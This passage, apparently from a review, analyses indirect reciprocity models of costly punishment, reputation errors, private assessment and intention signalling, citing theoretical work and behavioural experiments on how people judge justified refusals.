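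The losses don't make the CP norm unstable. At q = 0.4, a follower's payoff is −0.65. Someone who stops punishing gains 0.15 but loses 0.72 from having a bad reputation more often. Someone who refuses everybody ends up with −2.20. Everyone would be better off if the whole population stopped helping and punishing, but nobody gains by stopping alone.

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that this is the usual result. Wherever the CD norm is stable, it pays more than the CP norm. Punishment can therefore be the best choice only if q is below c/b, and there it must also pay better than universal refusal. Combining the two requirements gives a simple limit:

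α + β < b + c.

In the example, α + β is 4.5 and b + c is 3, so punishment is not the best choice at any level of accuracy. Ohtsuki and colleagues' own example has the same b, c and α but a lower β of 2. The CP norm is then the most efficient stable norm for q between 3/7 and 1/2. In that range, more than a quarter of judgements are wrong, and followers never earn more than 0.125, an eighth of the net gain from one act of help. If β rises to 2.5, the range disappears.

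Harsher punishment thus lowers the accuracy needed for the norm to be stable but raises the accuracy needed for it to be worth having.

This comparison does not predict which norm a population will have. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that a population may stay at an inefficient equilibrium for a long time. They also simulated two groups, one with a CD norm and one with a CP norm. Members sometimes compared earnings with the other group and moved if it was doing better, and the more efficient norm took over quickly. People who have no such neighbouring group, or who cannot leave their own, cannot escape an inefficient norm this way.

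Stability also doesn't show that the enforced behaviour is useful, because the CP conditions don't require b to exceed c. With β = 4, punishment could make people give up 1 so that somebody else gains 0.5, as long as q is above 0.22. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that universal refusal is always better in such a case.

### When refusals pass for help

In that analysis, observers always see correctly what the donor did, and make mistakes only in recording the name. Murase instead considers observers who can mistake a refusal for help, since free-riders have reason to disguise their refusals, while people who help want others to notice. Observers recognise a refusal with probability ξ, the *detectability* of refusal, and otherwise take it for help. They always recognise real help and punishment.

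A donor who refuses a good recipient now risks a bad name only if observers notice. The conditions for helping good recipients become

qξb > c under a CD norm, and qξ(b + β) > c under a CP norm.

The condition for punishing bad recipients, q(b + β) > α, stays the same under Murase's most robust CP norm. That norm assigns a bad reputation to donors who either help a bad recipient or refuse to, so a donor who refuses help instead of punishing gains nothing if the refusal is mistaken for help.

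In the example, with q close to 1, the CD norm deters free-riding only if ξ is above 0.5, while the CP norm does so if ξ is above 1/6. Suppose observers notice one refusal in five (ξ = 0.2). A player who refuses to help a good recipient saves 1. Under the CD norm, the player loses 2 if noticed, or 0.4 on average, and so comes out ahead by free-riding. Under the CP norm, the player loses 6 if noticed, or 1.2 on average, which is more than the refusal saves.

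The thresholds are the same as for q, but the effect on earnings is completely different. The table compares two populations in which a refusal is equally likely to damage the donor's reputation.

| | Names often wrong | Refusals often unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judgement, q | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Detectability of refusal, ξ | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Combined, qξ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CD norm | unstable | unstable |
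| People with a bad name under the CP norm | 30% | 2% |
| Earnings under the CP norm | −0.65 | 0.89 |

If reputations are often wrong, many people who helped get bad reputations, and others punish them. An unnoticed refusal, by contrast, only gives someone a better reputation than they deserve. The threat of punishment still deters free-riders, and donors rarely have to carry it out. As q approaches 1, followers of the CP norm earn the full b − c.

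Low detectability also matters for the choice between CD norms. Followers of Stern Judging refuse to help bad recipients, and they get a bad reputation when observers mistake the refusal for help. The same mistake is harmless under Simple Standing. At μ = 0.02 and ξ = 0.6, 98% of people have good reputations under Simple Standing and 96.8% under Stern Judging.

Harsher punishment can make up for poor detection only up to a point. At μ = 0.02, if observers notice only one refusal in ten, β has to be at least 8.4, and followers earn about 0.80. If they notice one in twenty, β has to be about 19, and earnings fall to 0.59. If they notice fewer than about one in fifty, a punishment harsh enough to deter free-riders does more harm, by occasionally hitting people who were wrongly named, than all the help is worth.

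The result also depends heavily on which kind of mistake observers make. If observers in the right-hand column of the table also mistake one act of help in ten for a refusal, the share of people with bad reputations rises from 2% to nearly 11%, and earnings drop from 0.89 to about 0.42. Murase suggests that a society could produce the favourable kind of error on purpose, by treating people as good whenever it is unclear what they did.

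### Which errors punishment can offset

Heejeong Kim and Yohsuke Murase compared these results in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*. They considered five ways information can be faulty, each with its own measure of accuracy q, and assumed other mistakes were negligibly rare. The table applies their formulas to the same example. At q = 0.4, the CD norm is stable only in the first row.

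| What goes wrong | What q measures | CD stable for q above | CP stable for q above | Earnings under CP at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The community misses some acts | share of acts it learns of | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Some recipients' names are unknown | chance that a name is known | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Names are sometimes wrong | 1 − 2μ | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| Intended help sometimes fails | chance that it succeeds | 0.50 | 0 | −1.44 |
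| Refusals sometimes pass for help | detectability, ξ | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

When observers miss some acts, punishment becomes unnecessary because reputations change less often but matter for longer. Kim and Murase add that this assumes people stay in the community for a long time. If they don't, someone with a bad reputation may never get the chance to repair it and so has no reason to help.

The second row describes what Kim and Murase call *reputation fading*. With probability 1 − q, neither the donor nor the observers know the recipient's reputation. For everyone to get help, donors have to help these recipients too, but then free-riders also get help whenever their bad reputation is unknown. At q = 0.4, a good reputation is therefore worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under a norm that refuses bad recipients, which is less than the cost of helping. If donors punish known bad recipients instead,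 a good reputation is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Kim and Murase compare this rule, which helps recipients whose reputation is unknown and punishes only those known to be bad, to "innocent until proven guilty".

Punishment does worst when attempts to help fail. Someone who meant to help but couldn't gets a bad reputation, and the next donor punishes them. At q = 0.4, more than a third of the population has a bad reputation at any time. The threat of punishment is strong enough to keep the CP norm stable however often help fails, but its followers have negative payoffs unless help succeeds at least 82% of the time.

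Kim and Murase conclude that punishment works when faulty information does not reduce cooperation, and that people "should not" have to use it often. In the example, people must help at least four and a half times for each time they punish, or the population would do better if everyone refused to help. This condition is easily met when reputations are unknown or refusals go unnoticed, because neither gives helpful people a bad reputation.

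Their conclusion that punishment is ineffective against wrong names and failed help holds for β = 4, but milder punishment can be effective. For wrong names, the limit is α + β < b + c, as above. For failed help, the same calculation gives α + β < c, so the punisher and the person punished would together have to lose less than a donor loses by helping once.

A 2006 experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski fits the rule that punishment works best when it is rare. People played a group game in which they could contribute to a common fund, then pay to punish one another, and then decide whom to help. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite the finding that the chance to give or refuse help reduced punishment, though they caution that the set-up is not directly comparable with their model. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that punishment became much rarer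 but did not disappear, that the remaining punishments were severe and fell mainly on free-riders, and that the groups did better overall. Most of the people punished in the experiment had therefore earned it, whereas in the models above everyone follows the norm and only the victims of mistakes have bad reputations.

### Punishing, and paying to apologise

All these norms ignore the donor's own reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for norms that take it into account, for any error rate. An action is the best choice if, compared with each alternative, the increase in the donor's chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the value of a good reputation, exceeds the extra cost. Cooperating costs c, defecting costs 0 and punishing costs α.

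The value of a good name is now more complicated, because people with good and bad names may act differently as donors:

value of a good name = (extra gain as recipient − extra spending as donor) / (1 − s).

Here s is the probability that someone with a good name still has one after their next turn as donor, minus the probability that someone with a bad name has a good one after theirs. If the donor's own name makes no difference, then s and the extra spending are both zero, and the value is b or b + β as before.

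As errors become negligible, the deterministic norms that are stable and fully cooperative fall into six classes. In all of them, good donors help good recipients.

| What a good donor does to a bad recipient | What a bad donor does to a good recipient | Stable if |
|---|---|---|
| refuses | helps | b > c |
| punishes | helps | b + β > c and b + β > α |
| refuses | refuses | b > 2c |
| punishes | refuses | b + β > 2c and b + β > c + α |
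| refuses | punishes | b > 2c − α |
| punishes | punishes | b + β > 2c − α and b + β > c |

The first row contains the leading eight. In the third row, people with a bad name can regain a good one without helping anyone. A bad name therefore saves them c, which reduces the value of a good name to b − c, and this must still exceed c. In each pair of rows with the same entry in the second column, cooperation survives at a lower benefit when people punish bad recipients instead of refusing to help them, as long as α is not too high.

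In the fifth row, strangely, donors with a bad reputation harm a good recipient, and observers think well of them for it. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret the act as an apology. A higher cost to the donor, α, makes the norm easier to sustain because it reduces what people save by having a bad reputation. The harm to the recipient, β, does not appear in the condition, so an equally costly act that hurt nobody would work just as well.

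In these models, then, harming someone at a cost to oneself can count as either enforcing a norm or making amends, and observers can tell which only if they know the norm and the reputations of the people involved. Everyone knows both under public assessment, so the stability results still hold. But the cost of an act alone does not show that it was a justified punishment.

### Punishers living among free-riders

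The calculations so far assume that everyone follows one norm. If free-riders are always present, punishment may also deter them and change how many there are. Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, analyse a population of reciprocators, free-riders and unconditional helpers, with public reputations and no mistakes.

Their reciprocators help the next person they meet, regardless of reputation, if they received help in the previous round. Otherwise, they follow a CP norm. Observers think well only of people who do exactly this. Because unconditional helpers never punish, they have bad reputations as long as free-riders are around.

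Reciprocators and free-riders can coexist. When reciprocators are common, most of them have just received help and pass it on to anyone, so free-riders do well. As free-riders spread, fewer reciprocators have just received help, so more of them check the recipient's reputation before helping. The table shows the stable mix for b = 3, c = 1 and, where donors punish, α = 0.5.

| Punishment | Share of reciprocators | Rate of help | Average earnings | Share of reciprocators needed to get started |
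|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | 0.75 | none |
| β = 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 0.63 | 33% |
| β = 1.5 | 70% | 63% | 1.13 | 18% |

With β = 1.5, free-riders earn less, and their share falls from 50% to 30%. Only about 6% of meetings end in punishment. The average loss from punishment is 0.13 per person, and the extra help is worth about four times that. With β = 0.5, the punisher loses as much as the person punished, the share of free-riders stays at 50%, and everyone earns less. For these values, punishment raises average earnings only if β exceeds about 0.63.

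The last column shows a drawback of punishment. Even a few reciprocators can spread among free-riders without it, but a small group that punishes loses too much payoff by doing so and dies out. Sasaki and Uchida's model thus has two stable outcomes, the mixture and universal refusal.

They call punishment "productive" when a mixture's earnings are higher with it than without it. This is a low standard. In the earlier running example, with the same b and c, followers of Stern Judging earned 1.96 under public assessment, even with 2% of judgements wrong.

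Sasaki and Uchida argue that the mixture holds up better when keeping track of names and past events has a cost. In an error-free population where everyone follows a plain CP norm, nobody has a bad name, so followers and unconditional helpers earn the same. If following the norm takes any extra effort, unconditional helpers do better and spread, and free-riders then exploit them. In the mixture, free-riders keep unconditional helpers out, because both have bad names but unconditional helpers also lose c every time. With β = 1.5, the mixture survives as long as the cost of keeping track is below about 0.27.

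The plain CP norm is less fragile than this comparison suggests, because real observers make mistakes. At μ = 0.02, a few people always have bad reputations, and an unconditional helper loses reputation by helping them. A follower of the norm then earns about 0.10 more than an unconditional helper, so the norm can withstand a tracking cost of up to about that amount. Sasaki and Uchida leave mistakes and private assessment for later work. Their assessment rule needs a lot of information, since observers have to know both the recipient's reputation and whether the donor received help in the previous round.

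Ozaki and Ihara (2025), in *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency*, found nearly the reverse: punishment helped cooperation start but not last. In their model, people meet in groups of three, and the third person can give up some payoff to punish a donor who refuses to help a recipient with a good reputation. Observers use Image Scoring but also give punishers a good reputation, so someone with a bad one can restore their reputation by punishing, without waiting for a chance to help.

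In one of their examples, b = 15, c = 10, α = 10 and β = 20, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. Without punishment, helpers spread among free-riders only if they already make up about 89% of the population. Punishment lowers this threshold to about 48%. It could help here because Image Scoring already needed a large initial share of helpers, whereas Sasaki and Uchida's reciprocators could spread from small numbers until punishment was added.

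Ozaki and Ihara also simulated 100 people over 100,000 generations, with intended help failing 5% of the time, and let both punishment and the habit of giving punishers credit evolve. Populations reached cooperation much sooner than without these traits, but it did not last longer. Ozaki and Ihara suggest that punishment may even have hastened its collapse, because people also punished donors whose help had failed by accident.

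## Does paying to punish separate punishers from free-riders when opinions differ?

The models of punishment so far assume that everyone agrees on who is bad. If opinions are private, punishment might also help distinguish punishers from free-riders. When Ann refuses to help Bob, she saves the cost of helping, just as a free-rider does, so Carl can't judge her without an opinion about what Bob deserves. If she instead pays α to punish Bob, she ends the round poorer, so Carl can rule out that she was trying to save money, whatever he thinks of Bob.

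### An untested hypothesis

In the discussion of the paper on hard-to-detect refusals, Murase suggests that costly punishment may be particularly effective under private assessment because it could help distinguish free-riders from people who punish justifiably. Murase makes the suggestion in a single sentence without spelling out the reasoning, but the natural reading is the argument about saving money.

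No one seems to have tested the hypothesis in a model with private opinions yet. Kim and Murase's *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) leaves private assessment to future work, as do Sasaki and Uchida in their model of reciprocators who punish. Glynatsi and colleagues give exact stability conditions that cover punishment, but only for a population in which everyone shares the same opinion of each person.

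The calculations below extend Murase and Hilbe's equations for private opinions to donors with three actions. They do not come from a published study. Everyone follows a CP norm, helping the good and punishing the bad. Observers always see the donor's action correctly but record the wrong verdict with probability μ = 0.02. The other values are b = 3, c = 1 and β = 3, and α varies. Deviants differ from everyone else only in whom they help, refuse or punish.

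As under public assessment, a good name is worth b + β, which is 6 in this example.

### Approving everything except refusal

If paying proves good faith, observers could approve of every donor who pays to help or punish and disapprove of every donor who refuses, whoever the recipient is.

This rule removes the damage done by private opinions. Followers always either help or punish, so every correct verdict on them is good, and h is 1 − μ = 0.98. That is the same share as under public assessment, even if people agree about others only by chance. Observers consider free-riders good only by mistake, 2% of the time, compared with 14% under Simple Standing and 50% under Stern Judging when opinions are independent. So far, these results strongly support the hypothesis.

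The problem is that helping and punishing now earn exactly the same reputation, so donors do best by choosing whichever reduces their own payoff less, no matter who the recipient is. The table shows payoffs over one turn as donor and one as recipient, in a population where nearly everyone follows the norm.

| Cost of punishing, α | Follower | Helps everyone | Punishes everyone | Refuses everyone |
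|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.88 | 2.38 | −2.88 |
| 1.5 | 1.87 | 1.88 | 1.38 | −2.88 |

If α is below c, people gain by punishing everyone, including people they think well of. As these punishers spread, a good reputation loses its value because they punish people regardless of it. At α = 0.5, once fewer than about 9% of people still follow the norm, people lose more by punishing than they gain, and free-riders do best.

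If α is above c, people gain by helping everyone. The advantage is only about 0.01, because so few recipients have a bad reputation, but nothing offsets it. As unconditional helpers spread, free-riders can eventually exploit them.

This is the same flaw as in Image Scoring, since the judgment doesn't depend on the recipient. A result by Peña and colleagues suggests the same problem, although their norms contain only helping and refusing and their observers share opinions. They prove that if actions never fail, a norm is consistent exactly when its followers have good reputations more often than anyone who departs from its action rule. Under the rule above, people who follow it, people who help everyone and people who punish everyone all have good reputations 98% of the time.

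The same conflict appears in Kim and Murase's list of stable CP norms. Observers can approve of punishing a good recipient only if α is above c, because otherwise donors would punish good recipients instead of helping them. Observers can approve of helping a bad recipient only if α is below c, because otherwise donors would help bad recipients instead of punishing them. No value of α allows both. In their model, some recipients also have an unknown reputation, and observers can approve of punishing them only if α is above c. Three of the eight possible combinations of these rules would require α to be both above and below c, which leaves five stable norms.

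Kim and Murase assume public assessment, so the conflict does not come from disagreement. A rule that approves of everything except refusal fails even when everyone agrees.

If recipients are only good or bad, there are four possible rules. Under all four, observers approve of helping the good and punishing the bad, and condemn every refusal. The rules differ in whether observers approve of helping the bad and whether they approve of punishing the good.

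| Helping someone the observer considers bad | Punishing someone the observer considers good | Can be stable under public assessment if | Good opinions of followers when opinions are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | never | 0.98 |
| condemn | approve | α > c | 0.875 |
| approve | condemn | α < c | 0.875 |
| condemn | condemn | α above or below c | 0.50 |

The last rule, the consistent one, is also the CP norm that Murase found to be stable in the widest range of conditions. With private opinions, it does as badly as Stern Judging because under both, an observer approves of a donor only if the two agree about the recipient. Consistency helps a norm keep out deviants when everyone shares an opinion, but it also makes every verdict depend on that agreement.

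### The disputes move from refusals to help

The rule in the second row suits Murase's idea best because observers always approve of punishment. They also condemn any refusal, and approve of help only if they think the recipient is good. The rule requires punishing to cost more than helping.

Suppose Ann thinks badly of Bob and Carl thinks well of him. If Ann punishes Bob, Carl approves of her, even though he would have helped Bob himself. Her punishment therefore doesn't start a chain of misunderstandings, as her refusal to help Bob did under Simple Standing.

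But now suppose that Carl is the donor. He helps Bob, and Ann condemns him for helping someone she considers bad. Under Simple Standing, everybody would have considered Carl good for helping. Ann and Carl's disagreement about Bob still damages someone's reputation, but now it is the helper's.

The equation for h shows that nothing has improved on average. With independent opinions, the donor thinks the recipient is bad with probability 1 − h, punishes and gets approval. With probability h the donor helps, and the observer approves with probability h. So

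h = (1 − 2μ)(1 − h + h²) + μ.

This is the equation for Simple Standing, and at μ = 0.02 it again gives h = 0.875. Condemned refusals are as common under Simple Standing as condemned acts of help are under the punishing norm, at 7/64 of all decisions. Donors refuse an eighth of the time under Simple Standing, and observers condemn seven-eighths of those refusals, while under the punishing norm donors help seven-eighths of the time and observers condemn an eighth of those acts.

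An undeserved bad name does more harm under the punishing norm, though, because others pay to punish the people who have one. At α = 1.5, followers of this norm earn 1.19, compared with 1.75 under Simple Standing, even though the share of good opinions is the same.

The next table shows whether deviants can do better. In the rows with r = 0.5, something has brought people's opinions halfway into line.

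| Opinion correlation, r | Cost of punishing, α | Follower | Helps everyone | Punishes everyone | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.38 | −2.88 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.88 | −2.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 1.67 | 1.38 | −2.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 0.88 | −2.88 |

Free-riders do very badly in every row, so paying to punish does separate punishers from free-riders. The problem is the two types who also pay but ignore whom they are dealing with. When opinions are independent, one of these types always does better than the followers, except at a single price of punishing, about 1.72, where all three earn the same.

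No other assessment rule can avoid this. When opinions are independent, Ann's expected return from an action A toward Bob is

(1 − 2μ)(b + β)[h × R(good, A) + (1 − h) × R(bad, A)] − cost of A,

apart from a constant that is the same for every action. Nothing in this expression depends on what Ann thinks of Bob, so whichever action is best for her toward Bob is best toward everyone. This is the argument that Murase and Hilbe made for helping and refusing, and a third action doesn't change it. Punishment can tell Carl that Ann is not a free-rider. It can't give her a reason to act on her own opinion of Bob if that opinion tells her nothing about Carl's.

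### How much agreement does the punishing norm need?

If opinions are correlated, Ann's opinion of Bob helps her predict Carl's. Carl thinks badly of Bob with probability (1 − h)(1 − r) when Ann thinks well of Bob, and with the larger probability 1 − h(1 − r) when she thinks badly of him.

By helping instead of punishing, Ann saves α − c but risks the disapproval of anyone who thinks badly of Bob. She should help people she likes and punish people she dislikes when this saving is large enough to cover the smaller risk but too small to cover the larger one:

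(1 − 2μ)(1 − h)(1 − r)(b + β) < α − c < (1 − 2μ)[1 − h(1 − r)](b + β).

Both actions must also pay better than refusing, which they easily do in most of the examples below.

Subtracting the left side from the right gives the width of the range that α can lie in:

(1 − 2μ) × r × (b + β).

The width of the range is proportional to r, so at r = 0 the range shrinks to the single point in the earlier table. At r = 0.5, h is about 0.963 and α − c must lie between about 0.11 and 2.99. With c = 1, any α between about 1.11 and 3.99 works.

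The next table gives the range for other values of r and compares followers' earnings with those under two norms that only refuse help. All figures are for b = 3, and "unstable" means that some other way of treating recipients earns at least as much.

| Opinion correlation, r | Stable range of α | Punishing norm, α = 1.5 | Stern Judging | Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unstable | unstable | unstable |
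| 0.25 | 1.27 to 2.71 | 1.60 | 1.31 | unstable |
| 0.5 | 1.11 to 3.99 | 1.76 | 1.75 | unstable |
| 0.75 | 1.04 to 5.36 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 to 5.76 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

In the last row, the upper limit comes from the need for punishing to pay better than refusing.

Punishment is wasteful when people agree a great deal, as Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak found under public assessment, but it has an advantage when they agree only a little. At r = 0.25 and this benefit, unconditional helpers can invade Simple Standing, and about a third of opinions under Stern Judging are bad. The punishing norm is stable, and only about 6% of opinions under it are bad. This is the strongest support for Murase's hypothesis in these calculations.

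The advantage is fragile because the table takes r as given. In a real population, r depends on who observes each act, whether people gossip and which norm they follow.

Suppose everyone watches every act and judges it privately. Under Simple Standing, observers agree about a donor again whenever the donor helps. Under the punishing norm, they agree again whenever the donor punishes, but when the donor helps, any disagreement about the recipient carries over to the donor. Donors help far more often than they punish, so the punishing norm restores agreement less often.

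The method that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki used for Simple Standing gives the size of the effect. Just after Ann punishes someone, 98% of people think well of her. If Carl then helps Ann, the 2% who think badly of her condemn him, and observers also make new mistakes, so about 96% think well of him. About 94% think well of someone who helps Carl, and approval keeps falling with each donor until one thinks badly of the recipient and punishes. Averaged over everybody, h is about 0.89, and r is about 0.05, compared with 0.46 under Simple Standing.

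With r that low, the punishing norm can be stable only when α is between about 1.60 and 1.86, whereas Simple Standing and Stern Judging can't be stable at these values. But when α is 1.7, followers of the punishing norm earn less than 0.02 more than people who help everyone, and nothing in the model explains why α would fall in this range.

If punishing costs less than helping, observers have to use the rule in the third row of the earlier table, which always approves of help but approves of punishment only if they think the recipient deserved it. Help then restores agreement as it does under Simple Standing, so r is again about 0.46 when everyone watches. But at α = 0.5 and b = β = 3, the norm needs an r above about 0.91, because helping always earns a good reputation, which is worth so much that people would rather help those they dislike than punish them. Simple Standing has the same weakness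 but needs only 0.64 at this benefit. The threat of punishment makes the problem worse here because it raises the value of a good reputation, while observers still approve just as much of helping the undeserving.

Nobody has tested the punishing norm against people who judge others by a different rule, either.

### Giving something up without harming anyone

The argument about saving money requires only that Ann pay something, not that Bob suffer. In *The Price of Being Seen to Be Just*, Tanaka, Ohtsuki and Ohtsubo (2016) proposed a strategy in which a donor who has not helped can give up an amount s without affecting the recipient. Observers think well of anyone who helped or gave up s, and badly only of people who kept the money.

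Tanaka and colleagues call this the intention signalling strategy. It is meant to spare observers from needing to know anything about the recipient. Tanaka and colleagues note that experiments on whether people use such knowledge have given mixed results. A signal also puts the burden on the person whose reputation is at risk. Earlier models treated people as passive objects of judgement, but in everyday life people apologise, explain themselves and sometimes display regret.

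They set s, what a donor gives up to signal, equal to c, what a donor gives up to help, so a donor who refuses to help and then signals saves nothing. If s were smaller than c, free-riders could keep a good reputation while giving up less than helpers do.

Their analysis tests the strategy against free-riders who never signal and unconditional helpers who never signal. Let ω be the probability that the game continues for another round. If intended help rarely fails, followers do better than both rivals when

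ω > 2c/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the game must therefore last more than two rounds on average. Free-riders lose because nobody helps them after their first turn as donor. Unconditional helpers lose because their help sometimes fails, and without a signal they then have a bad reputation until their next turn as donor.

If help fails with probability e, the condition becomes e < 1 − (2 − ω)c/(ωb). In a very long game, this becomes e < 1 − c/b, so at b = 3 the strategy can tolerate failures up to two-thirds of the time. When failures are rare, the payoff a player gives up to send the signal does not affect the contest with free-riders, but a larger loss makes it harder to keep out unconditional helpers, who avoid that loss.

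Signals use up resources, so a group of signallers always earns less than a group of unconditional helpers, but it can earn more than a group following Simple Standing. Tanaka simulated groups of 20 people over 100 rounds, with each group following only one of these last two strategies. When the benefit b was more than twice the cost c, the signallers earned more at every positive error rate tested. A signaller whose help fails loses c once and returns to good standing. A follower of Simple Standing whose help fails may miss out on b before recovering, so signalling earns more when b is large.

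The strategy should work just as well with private opinions, because observers don't use their opinion of the recipient. Ann can refuse Bob, give up her money and keep her good reputation with both Carl and Dora. The strategy is therefore the harmless equivalent of approving everything except refusal, and it has the same weakness.

Someone who never helps but always gives up the money afterwards earns the same as a follower, because both pay c on every turn as donor, the follower either as help or as a signal, and both always have a good name. Such people can therefore drift into the population, and the more of them there are, the less help anyone gets. People who help everyone and signal only when their help fails also earn the same as followers.

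Changing s breaks the tie but doesn't solve the problem, because donors then do best by never helping and always signalling if s is below c, and by helping everyone if s is above c. Tanaka and colleagues did not include either of these rivals, and they describe their result as a first step towards showing that the strategy is evolutionarily stable. In the thesis, Tanaka concludes that a group of signallers is evolutionarily stable, but the analysis of two other rivals doesn't establish this.

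### What people did with the option

Tanaka and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 107 and 102 students at a Japanese university. The students believed they were playing a donation game with five other people, but a computer program controlled all their partners. They played 50 practice rounds, then 100 more rounds.

Donors received 5 yen and could give it to the recipient, who then got 10. The computer turned one gift in ten into a refusal and told the donor when this happened. In the signalling condition, donors who had not given could throw away the 5 yen, though nobody called this a "signal". Later donors saw whether a recipient had given, had refused and thrown the money away, or had refused and kept it.

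In the standing condition, donors could not throw money away, but they saw the information needed to recognise a justified refusal: whether the recipient had given on the previous occasion, and whether the recipient's partner at the time had been a giver or a refuser.

The two experiments differed in what participants could learn from others. In the first, participants never found out whether a particular donor had given them anything, so they could not learn how people responded to the signal. In the second, they found out each time, and four of their five partners followed the strategy under study, while the fifth always refused.

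The table shows how often donors threw the money away after each kind of refusal. A refusal counted as justified if the recipient had refused and kept the money.

| What happened | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended help failed | 57% | 70% |
| Justified refusal | 23% | 75% |
| Unjustified refusal | 7% | 51% |

In the first experiment's signalling condition, 48 of the 52 participants used the option at least once to throw the money away after refusing, although they had no sign that it would benefit them. Thirteen participants refused nearly everyone and threw the money away less than 1% of the time. Nineteen refused mainly those who had kept the money, and threw it away 34% of the time. Throwing the money away was therefore good evidence that someone was not a free-rider, but even the participants who refused selectively usually kept it, so keeping it was poor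 evidence of free-riding.

In the second experiment, people used the signal much more, but it was less informative to observers. Donors threw the money away after half of their unjustified refusals, so the signal was only about one and a half times as common after a justified refusal as after an unjustified one, compared with more than three times as common in the first experiment. Once people learn that a signal restores their reputation, they have a reason to use it whatever their motive for refusing. This resembles the deviant who always refuses and always pays.

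In some of these cases, the participant may have been signalling honestly. The researchers counted a refusal as unjustified if the recipient had refused somebody and thrown the money away. A participant who did not accept that signal may have thought the recipient deserved to be refused, in which case the refusal was justified by the participant's own standards.

In both experiments, participants gave more often to recipients who had thrown the money away than to those who had kept it. In the first experiment, they preferred recipients who had given to those who had thrown the money away, but in the second there was no significant difference between these two groups. Participants also thought that people who threw the money away had better intentions than people who kept it.

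Participants in the standing condition made less use of what they knew. In the first experiment, they gave no more to people who had refused a refuser than to people who had refused a giver. In the second, they distinguished the two but still treated justified refusers worse than givers. In questionnaires after both experiments, they rated the intentions of justified refusers more favourably, so they seem to have understood the difference better than they acted on it. Decisions were about 0.3 seconds faster in the signalling condition of the second experiment, though not significantly faster in the first. Tanaka takes this to suggest that a signal is easier to interpret than the history of someone's partner.

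These results support the part of Murase's hypothesis that people read a cost as evidence of motive. They don't test the rest, because nobody in the signalling condition harmed anyone and everyone saw the same accurate record of what a recipient had done. The participants' partners were programs that could not learn, so the experiments can't show whether signalling would arise or last among real players. The price was fixed at 5 yen, the same as the cost of helping. Tanaka notes that people who could choose how much to give up might behave differently, and that strict observers could drive the price up.

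### Is harm necessary?

The change that worked for punishment also works for a harmless signal. Observers can approve of refusing and signalling in every case, but of help only if they think well of the recipient. The stability condition is the same as for the punishing norm, with s in place of α and β = 0. The table compares the two for b = 3, c = 1, μ = 0.02 and r = 0.5.

| | Punishing, β = 3 | Harmless signal |
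|---|---|---|
| Share of good opinions | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Stable price of the act | 1.11 to 3.99 | 1.05 to 2.49 |
| Follower's earnings at a price of 1.5 | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| Free-rider's earnings | −2.88 | 0.06 |

Harm doesn't affect how well observers can recognise a follower. It increases what a player loses by having a bad name, which doubles the range of prices at which the norm is stable. It also lowers what followers earn, because some of them have a bad name through no fault of their own. At these values, free-riders lose badly even without harm. The case for harm is the one from public assessment, where observers notice so few refusals that the threat of losing help isn't enough. That argument is about deterrence and has little to do with showing one's motives.

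A harmless signal can also show that someone failed to help by accident, which punishment can hardly do. If Ann tries to help Bob and fails, she can give up the money to show that she did not mean to keep it.

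## Do people give credit to those who punish or refuse the undeserving?

Most of the norms in the preceding sections rely on observers thinking well of people who refuse to help a bad recipient or pay to punish one. Researchers have tested both assumptions by showing participants what someone did, then asking for a rating or letting them decide how much money to give that person.

People excuse justified refusals about halfway, and they trust punishers in some settings but not others. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which everyone had the same accurate information, so it shows how people judge when they agree about who is bad.

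### Justified refusals get a neutral verdict

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people use Image Scoring or a standing rule. In their experiment, 23 groups of seven people played a helping game in which certain "NO players" never helped anyone. In one condition, donors saw only what the recipient had done before. In the other, they also saw the past choices of the people the recipient had helped or refused, so they could tell whether a refusal was justified. The extra information did not change how participants treated someone who had helped or refused a refuser.

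Donors also behaved as if they didn't expect to be excused for refusing NO players. Those who refused made up for it by being more generous to others, which would have been unnecessary if observers had seen the refusals as justified. Milinski and colleagues concluded that the results were largely compatible with Image Scoring, and suggested that a standing rule might demand too much working memory.

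Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, removed the memory problem by using short written scenarios. They ran three experiments in Japan, each with a different group of 200 people. In the first scenario, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift; in the second, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice; and the third is an anonymous giving game. In each, the recipient was good or bad, and the donor helped or refused. Participants then rated the donor's reliability and likeability and their own sympathy for the donor. The three ratings were added to give a total between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9.

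| Median rating of the donor | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median rating for a justified refusal is exactly neutral in all three experiments. The ratings had a single peak in the middle. If some participants had used Image Scoring and others Simple Standing, there would have been one peak at the bad end and another at the good end.

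The giving game is the closest of the three to the models, and a justified refusal in it scored only one point higher than an unjustified one, compared with three points higher in the everyday stories. The bad recipients in those stories were shirkers or gossips, and Yamamoto and colleagues told participants that they, like everyone else, disliked them. The bad recipient in the game had only kept the money five times out of five. People may want more than a record of refusals before they excuse someone for refusing in return.

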